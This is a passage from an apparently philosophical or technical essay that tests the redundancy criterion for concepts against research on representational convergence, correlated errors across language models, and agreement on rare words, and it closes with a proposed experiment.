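A defender of the redundancy criterion can rightly reply that newspapers, photographs and broadcasts are physical records and so part of the world too, and that a film star appears in more of them than most people do. But people made most of those records because they were already interested in her. Like the neighbours' memories of Grace's fox, the records can explain how a concept spreads but not why anyone wanted to spread it.

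Making the criterion relative to what a learner can observe is more promising, and the Moon's visibility already required this. The bus driver's neighbours meet him every week, so information about him is redundant across their encounters. A language model has only text, where he may not appear at all. The criterion then correctly predicts that his neighbours will have a concept of him and the model won't.

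But this makes it harder to distinguish the redundancy criterion from ordinary statistics, because any reasonable account of learning predicts that a learner will know more about things it has met more often. A more distinctive prediction is that two learners who read only copies of the same newspaper report should agree on its mistakes, because copying makes the mistakes redundant too, as with the fifty manuscripts of one chronicle. Counting mentions can't test this, because fifty copies and fifty independent reports both count as fifty mentions.

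### Whether shared data explains why models agree

The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that capable networks are coming to represent things in similar ways because they are all learning about the same reality. If true, it would support Wentworth and Lorell's wider view that the world leads different minds to the same concepts. A common objection is that the representations are similar because the networks have similar designs and learn from much the same human writing and photographs.

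One way to separate the two explanations is to compare models that learn from different kinds of data. Researchers can give a language model captions and a vision model the matching pictures, then check whether both treat the same items as similar. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that more capable language models still agree better with vision models, provided the captions are clean and informative. However, models that learn from different kinds of data agree much less than models that learn from the same kind, as expected if shared data explains part of the agreement. People also choose what to photograph and what to write about, so even pictures and text aren't independent evidence about the world.

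The measurements are also uncertain. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a model's response to a caption depends on both the scene and the wording. Two models can score differently because one is more sensitive to wording, even if both represent the scene equally well.

Agreement on wrong answers fits the objection better than the hypothesis. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one set of tests and 60 per cent on another, at least about twice as often as the baselines. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Some questions may mislead any reader, but a figure that high is hard to explain without shared data or a shared origin. Models that have all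 copied the same mistake will agree without being accurate, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accordingly treats the claim that models share a structure as separate from the claim that the structure is accurate.

But shared data doesn't guarantee agreement. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite an experiment in which networks with the same design learned different ways of representing a mathematical task, even though they were trained on the same data in the same order. The objection also hardly affects Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the same chunks. It is a more serious problem for the broader claim that minds with very different experiences would arrive at the same concepts, because current language models are all trained on similar data.

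### Agreement about rare words and individuals

If redundancy explains agreement, models should agree less about things that rarely appear in their training text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of models that had the same design and training text but different random starting values. The models ended up making similar predictions for common tokens, but their predictions for rare tokens were less alike at the end of training than at the start.

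The models' predictions were similar at first because the untrained models all gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. Their predictions then diverged as each model improved in a different way. The models were small, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and overall the larger ones' predictions converged again faster. The predictions of much larger models might therefore converge for rare tokens too.

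Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn passages into lists of numbers. For each word, they checked how far two models agreed on which other words were most similar to it. Agreement rose steadily with the word's frequency, $f$. The results fit random error proportional to $1/\sqrt f$, so a word that is 100 times rarer has about ten times as much error. Random error in an average shrinks in the same way as the number of measurements grows.

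Both results are consistent with the redundancy criterion, but ordinary statistics could explain them equally well. They also don't show how models represent individuals, because Bangachev and colleagues used common English words and Fehlauer and colleagues used tokens of every kind. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether separately trained models agree less about particular people, places or events that are mentioned less often.

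Researchers could test whether concepts track redundant information by training two language models on separate collections of text about the same real people, with no sources in common. They would then check whether the models distinguish the same people and ascribe the same facts to them. To separate redundancy from repetition, they could keep the number of mentions fixed and vary how many independent reports those mentions come from. The test should also include two people with the same name and similar lives, because the models could agree on every general fact about the pair and still mix them up.
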